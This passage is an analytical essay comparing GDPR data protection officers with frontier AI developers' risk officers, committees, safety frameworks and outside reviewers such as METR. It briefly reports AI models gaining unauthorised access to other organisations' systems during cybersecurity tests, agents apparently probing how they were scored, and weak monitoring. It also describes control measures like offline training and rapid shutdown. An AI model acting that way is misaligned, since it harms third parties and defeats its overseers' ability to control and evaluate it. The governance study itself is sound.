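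Rules of this kind also have a drawback, because they cover only the harms the states had already noticed. Somebody inside Meta still has to notice the next one. The accusation that Meta hid its findings suggests that people there had noticed this harm. If the accusation is true, the company's problem was what happened to the information afterwards.

### What would count as evidence of capture

A privacy office that never objects to anything may have come to serve the company it checks, or it may be so good that product teams fix their mistakes before asking for approval. Counting objections is therefore a poor way to tell whether an office has been captured, as is counting staff, reports or dollars.

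Comparing what an office approved with what outsiders later found would be more useful. Suppose the recruitment firm's fairness office approved ten models, and applicants later showed that four were unfair. If the office's files contained warnings about those four, managers had overruled it. If the files contained test results that showed the problem but no warning, it would be reasonable to suspect capture. If there were no test results, the office might have been captured, short of staff or bad at its job.

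Researchers could try to separate capture from incompetence by describing a product to privacy officers at several companies, telling half that it came from their own company and half that it came from a competitor. If the second group found many more faults, that would suggest that officers know how to spot the problems but go easy on their employer. Evidence against capture would include cases where a company delayed or cancelled a launch on its privacy office's advice, and lost revenue as a result, when no regulator or journalist was asking questions.

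Neither Waldman nor Bamberger and Mulligan measured how much harm privacy offices prevent, and no other study seems to have done so. Employment law is easier to study because researchers can count whom a company hires and promotes. Edelman could therefore compare companies' impressive procedures with the inequality that remained. But when a privacy officer persuades a team not to collect people's location, there is nothing to count. The only record may be an abandoned design in the company's files, and the company's lawyers would be reluctant to publish the harmful plans it dropped.

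Germany may offer a way round this. Its national duty to appoint a DPO depends partly on the number of staff, so researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, leaving out any that need a DPO for another reason. They would also need a measure that doesn't rely on the companies' own reports. They could ask each company for a copy of the data it holds on a test customer and check whether the answer is complete, or record what its app sends to advertisers. The study would show the duty's average effect, including at companies whose DPO has no time or budget. If parliament abolishes the duty, the researchers could check a few years later whether the companies that dropped their DPOs had started to collect more data.

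## How AI developers' arrangements compare with the data protection officer

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR. They set up their own officer roles, committees and advisory groups for AI risk and wrote the rules that govern them, mostly in safety frameworks that they can change when they like. Some of these bodies have more power than a DPO, but the people in them usually have less protection.

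### Who decides about risk

Anthropic's main post is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, makes the RSO responsible for carrying out the company's rules on catastrophic risk. The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, checks large contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for it, handles reports of violations, and decides how to interpret it. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

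A data protection officer (DPO) could not hold a job like that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). An employee who thinks a release broke the company's policy could end up complaining to the RSO who approved it. Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Staff can complain anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member is among those who receive it.

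The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The policy's governance commitments don't cover who appoints the RSO, on what grounds the company may remove one, or what happens if the chief executive wants to release a model and the RSO refuses.

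OpenAI has several bodies instead of one officer. Senior researchers lead the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself, and all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI gave this description in August 2026 to rebut a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree that different people now handle different subjects but disagree about whether the team still exists.

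Dividing the work by subject makes it easier to miss a problem that spans two subjects. The Hugging Face break-in was a cybersecurity incident, but the agents seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Someone responsible only for cybersecurity could reasonably leave that behavior to a colleague, so Jain would have to notice if nobody was dealing with it.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares the published frameworks of twelve developers, notes that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without this group. The leadership also appoints the group's members.

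The board's Safety and Security Committee is more powerful. It can demand reports from managers, and the board can reverse their decisions. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the committee as having the final say on new models. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, would join the committee. Christiano had just written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. A company that wanted a committee only for show would probably have picked someone else. But Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, so outsiders could not tell what the committee had done about them.

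Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", according to Stelling and colleagues, so those bodies cannot be compared with a DPO. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer and delegates decisions about risk to designated senior executives. At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports worrying results to the executive in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a committee that includes its chief responsible AI officer, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Amazon and G42 therefore involve both the legal department and the people who handle security or technology risk, rather than choosing between them.

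| | DPO under the GDPR | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's advisory group and board committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can stop a release | No | Yes, by withholding approval, unless someone can overrule the RSO | The group cannot, but the committee can |
| Freedom from instructions | Managers may not tell the DPO how to do the job | No such rule in the governance commitments | The group works for the leadership, while the committee can question it |
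| Protection from dismissal | The company may not dismiss the DPO for doing the job | None specific to the RSO, though the policy protects staff who report breaches | Managers choose the group's members but cannot dismiss directors |
| Access to the top | Reports directly to the highest management level | Works with the chief executive on the policy | The group advises the leadership, and the committee is part of the board |
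| Resources | The company must provide them | The RSO oversees the resources for the policy | The committee can demand information |
| No conflicting duties | Required | The RSO approves releases and handles complaints about them | The committee decides on releases and oversees the managers who propose them |
| A regulator to turn to | The DPO may consult it on any matter | No special right, but California protects some disclosures | No special right, but California protects some disclosures |

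The RSO's power to withhold approval is useful only if the RSO can use it without losing the job. A co-founder has some protection beyond written policy, because dismissing one would alarm investors and staff. If the next RSO were an ordinary employee with the same written duties, refusing the chief executive would be much riskier. OpenAI's committee members are safer from managers, but staff and investors can also put pressure on a board, as they did in 2023 when directors resigned after Altman's dismissal.

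### What the twelve frameworks commit to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a moderately detailed account with important gaps, and 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

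Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% for similar roles. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers couldn't tell whether that officer makes decisions or checks other people's. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the officer is independent in the way a data protection officer is meant to be.

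Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, also scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its independent internal audit covers its framework. However, it was unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures.

The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That 55-point gap was bigger than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could copy governance from banks and airlines but would have to invent ways of measuring AI risk. If that is right, most developers lack a risk officer because they haven't chosen to appoint one.

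The scores measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. A developer with an excellent internal auditor could score 0% for not mentioning it. Another could break its promises, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. The researchers did not judge how well a promised process would work, so a developer could raise its score by creating the kind of symbolic office that Edelman described. They disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance.

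### What has changed since the assessment

The scores for Anthropic come from the May 2025 version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. That may be true, but the change also removed a rule that the RSO could have held the company to.

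Other changes gave outsiders more influence. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the trust must approve the reviewers the company picks. The current policy's governance commitments still don't include an internal audit department. The policy relies instead on an internal review and a roughly annual check by an outside firm. The outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

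OpenAI made some changes in response to new laws. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own approach and can use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Staff may therefore have to work out which framework applies to a problem.

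Both companies have also paused work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

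These pauses are good evidence that the leaders of both companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that the officers and committees can restrain a chief executive, because one who already wants to pause doesn't need to be overruled. A better test would be a case in which the chief executive wanted to go ahead and the RSO or the board committee refused.

### What METR's reviews show about oversight at Anthropic

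In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering, among other things, the danger that its own models might work against it. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

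METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But it thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and it had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

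A member of the public who read only Anthropic's report could not have found that out. Even with METR's review, outsiders can't see the examples or tell whether anyone inside had already made the same criticisms. The RSO might have raised them and lost the argument, agreed with the report, or missed the problem. Each possibility would imply something different about how well the office works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an unusual internal check, a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it can hardly judge independently whether Claude models are trustworthy.

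METR then gained much more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave them computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This was a real concession, because none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed had included a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

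But METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors speed up their own work, which is a sensible reason for secrecy but also one that suits Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly what is missing.

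Having to show material to an outsider can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

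In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

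The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared METR's staff to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The risk of bad publicity would somewhat discourage Anthropic from removing METR's staff, but Anthropic might accept that risk if METR were about to publish something more damaging. The GDPR gives a DPO more security, even though a DPO usually has far less access to technical evidence than METR does.

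### What OpenAI has disclosed

Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The study covered four weeks in February and March 2026 (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

On 18 November OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research to use by staff and then to release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

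These details are more useful than a general promise to be careful, because an auditor with access could order a halt and time it. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, and the decision to give it could take much longer. If an engineer sees something odd at two in the morning in a training run that has already cost millions of dollars, what happens next depends on whether the engineer may stop the run alone, and on what happened to the last person who stopped one for no good reason. It is much easier for outsiders to learn how a safeguard is supposed to work than how managers treat the people who use it.

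### What the law asks of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring something like a DPO. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risks among four roles. The board or one of its committees oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners. Someone like the head of internal audit checks whether these arrangements work.

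The executive who does the monitoring must not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. This resembles the test that the CJEU applied to DPOs in *X-FAB*. A developer whose RSO also ran its research, for example as chief science officer, would have to give the monitoring to someone else. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code discourages retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. But it doesn't give the monitoring executive a DPO's protection against dismissal, and the chief executive can still tell that person how to do the job.

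California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what that governance is.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, the federal authorities or a superior. This protection is narrower than the GDPR's. Suppose an officer advised delaying a model for three months because a test was unconvincing, and the chief executive replaced the officer with someone less cautious. To rely on SB 53, the officer would have to show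 that the advice had disclosed a specific and substantial danger, but it may have disclosed only a gap in the evidence.

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither version required a protected officer like the data protection officer, so none of the three sets of rules does.

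GovAI describes developers' own frameworks as a foundation for all three. Edelman found that employers' procedures gradually came to define what a vague law required. In AI, the companies' procedures came first, and legislators based laws on them. This made sense when few people outside the companies knew how to manage such risks. But because the laws draw on those procedures, an officer who checks whether a developer complies may largely be checking it against rules the developer wrote.

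### Rules to enforce and people who complain

A DPO can tell a product manager that the GDPR forbids a plan, whereas an AI risk officer usually has to argue that a plan is too dangerous, and the company may never have defined an acceptable level of risk. Every developer that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept in terms outsiders could check. The rules an AI risk officer applies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the GDPR's articles on DPOs have been in force since 2018.

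This weakens the case for copying the DPO. Much of a DPO's authority comes from the law, which is why several privacy officers told Waldman they wanted stricter rules to show their executives. Even if a developer gave an AI risk officer a job for life, the officer would still have trouble winning an argument about whether a risk was "acceptable".

People can also complain about how a company handles their data. A rejected applicant can ask the recruitment firm for her data, write to its DPO and go to the regulator. Nobody outside an AI developer can complain that a model concealed something during a test, because nobody outside knows about it. Anthropic itself did not find its fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. Without outside complaints, warnings will probably have to come from inside, which strengthens the case for a protected office. The lack of complaints also suggests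 that the office would have less influence than a good DPO. German privacy officers owed much of their influence to fines, bad publicity and works councils, and an AI risk officer would have less support of this kind.

Hundreds of thousands of organisations have DPOs, partly because no regulator could visit them all. By contrast, only about a dozen companies had published frontier safety frameworks when Stelling and colleagues assessed them, and a government could afford to put a team of supervisors inside each. The state could then do the checking directly, which weakens the case for a DPO-like office. But banks have both supervisors and chief risk officers, and a supervisor needs someone inside the company who can say which projects to ask about and won't lose their job for answering.

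### Uncertain science and fast releases

Lawyers have a method for deciding whether a company has a legal basis for using someone's data, even when the question is hard. AI developers often lack a method for judging whether a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

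METR and Anthropic later examined much of the same evidence on a similar question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

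This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for independence. If a test result could mean two things, a team that has worked on a model for months will be tempted to choose the reassuring interpretation, even if everyone is honest. A protected officer could insist that the company also take the other interpretation seriously. But the officer would need to understand the research well enough to argue about it, which takes more than legal or security training. Many people with the right expertise have worked at one of the developers or have friends there. METR, for example, has disclosed such ties among its own staff.

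The speed of AI development makes a DPO's usual methods less useful. METR published its assessment of the mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so a company could have released a successor before anyone outside read the assessment. The GDPR gives regulators eight weeks or more to respond when a company consults them about a risky plan, which would also be slow for a developer that constantly retrains its models.

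Fast releases therefore weaken the case for an office that mainly writes advice and waits for replies. They also make a checker inside the company more useful, because an insider can start months before the launch and follow each new version. An insider can also raise a concern on the day a test goes wrong, if the rules allow that person to reach the board without going through the chief executive.

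### Staff who own shares

The GDPR's test for conflicts of interest concerns a DPO's duties and doesn't forbid a DPO to own shares in the company. For most companies this hardly matters, because a DPO's advice on matters such as a cookie banner won't affect the share price.

At a frontier AI developer, shares can be a large part of employees' pay, and delaying one model could affect the shares' value. Suppose a risk officer has a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $8 million. If delaying a model would lower the share price by 10%, the delay would cost the officer $800,000, or two years' salary. The officer would therefore have a financial reason not to recommend the delay, even without threats from a manager, and protection from dismissal would not remove it.

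Anthropic recognises this problem for its external reviewers. Neither they nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a financial interest in the company. The governance commitments include no such rule for the RSO, and a co-founder would be unlikely to meet it. Shareholdings strengthen the case for an independent office, but they also mean that copying the DPO role would not be enough. The company would also have to pay the officer without leaving them a stake in it, for example through a larger salary or shares that the officer must sell before starting the job.

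On the other hand, shares give the officer a reason to care about the company's long-term survival, so they probably encourage the officer to prevent accidents that would ruin it. They are a much weaker incentive to guard against a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, or one that might happen after the officer has sold.

### Harm that nobody can correct afterwards

Data protection law can limit the DPO to advising partly because it relies a good deal on correcting violations afterwards. If a company ignores its DPO and breaks the law, the regulator can fine it and order it to stop, and the victims can claim compensation. These measures don't fully repair the harm from a leak of someone's medical records, but the company and its competitors can learn from the case.

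There might be no chance to try again after the worst AI failures. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, which would not work for a biological weapon that kills millions or an AI system that nobody can switch off. A $1 million fine would be insignificant next to harm on that scale. The possibility of such harm is a strong reason to protect anyone who might object, because a single failure to speak up could be disastrous.

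The risk that a release could cause a disaster is a reason to give the officer responsible for AI risk more power than a DPO has, or at least a quick route to someone who can stop the release. If a developer can overrule its officer by writing down its reasons, the decision will be well documented, but the release might still cause the disaster. However, a veto would give the officer the same conflict of interest that Anthropic's RSO may already have. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the directors on a board committee have that conflict instead. They are harder for managers to remove, but they depend on managers for most of what they know.
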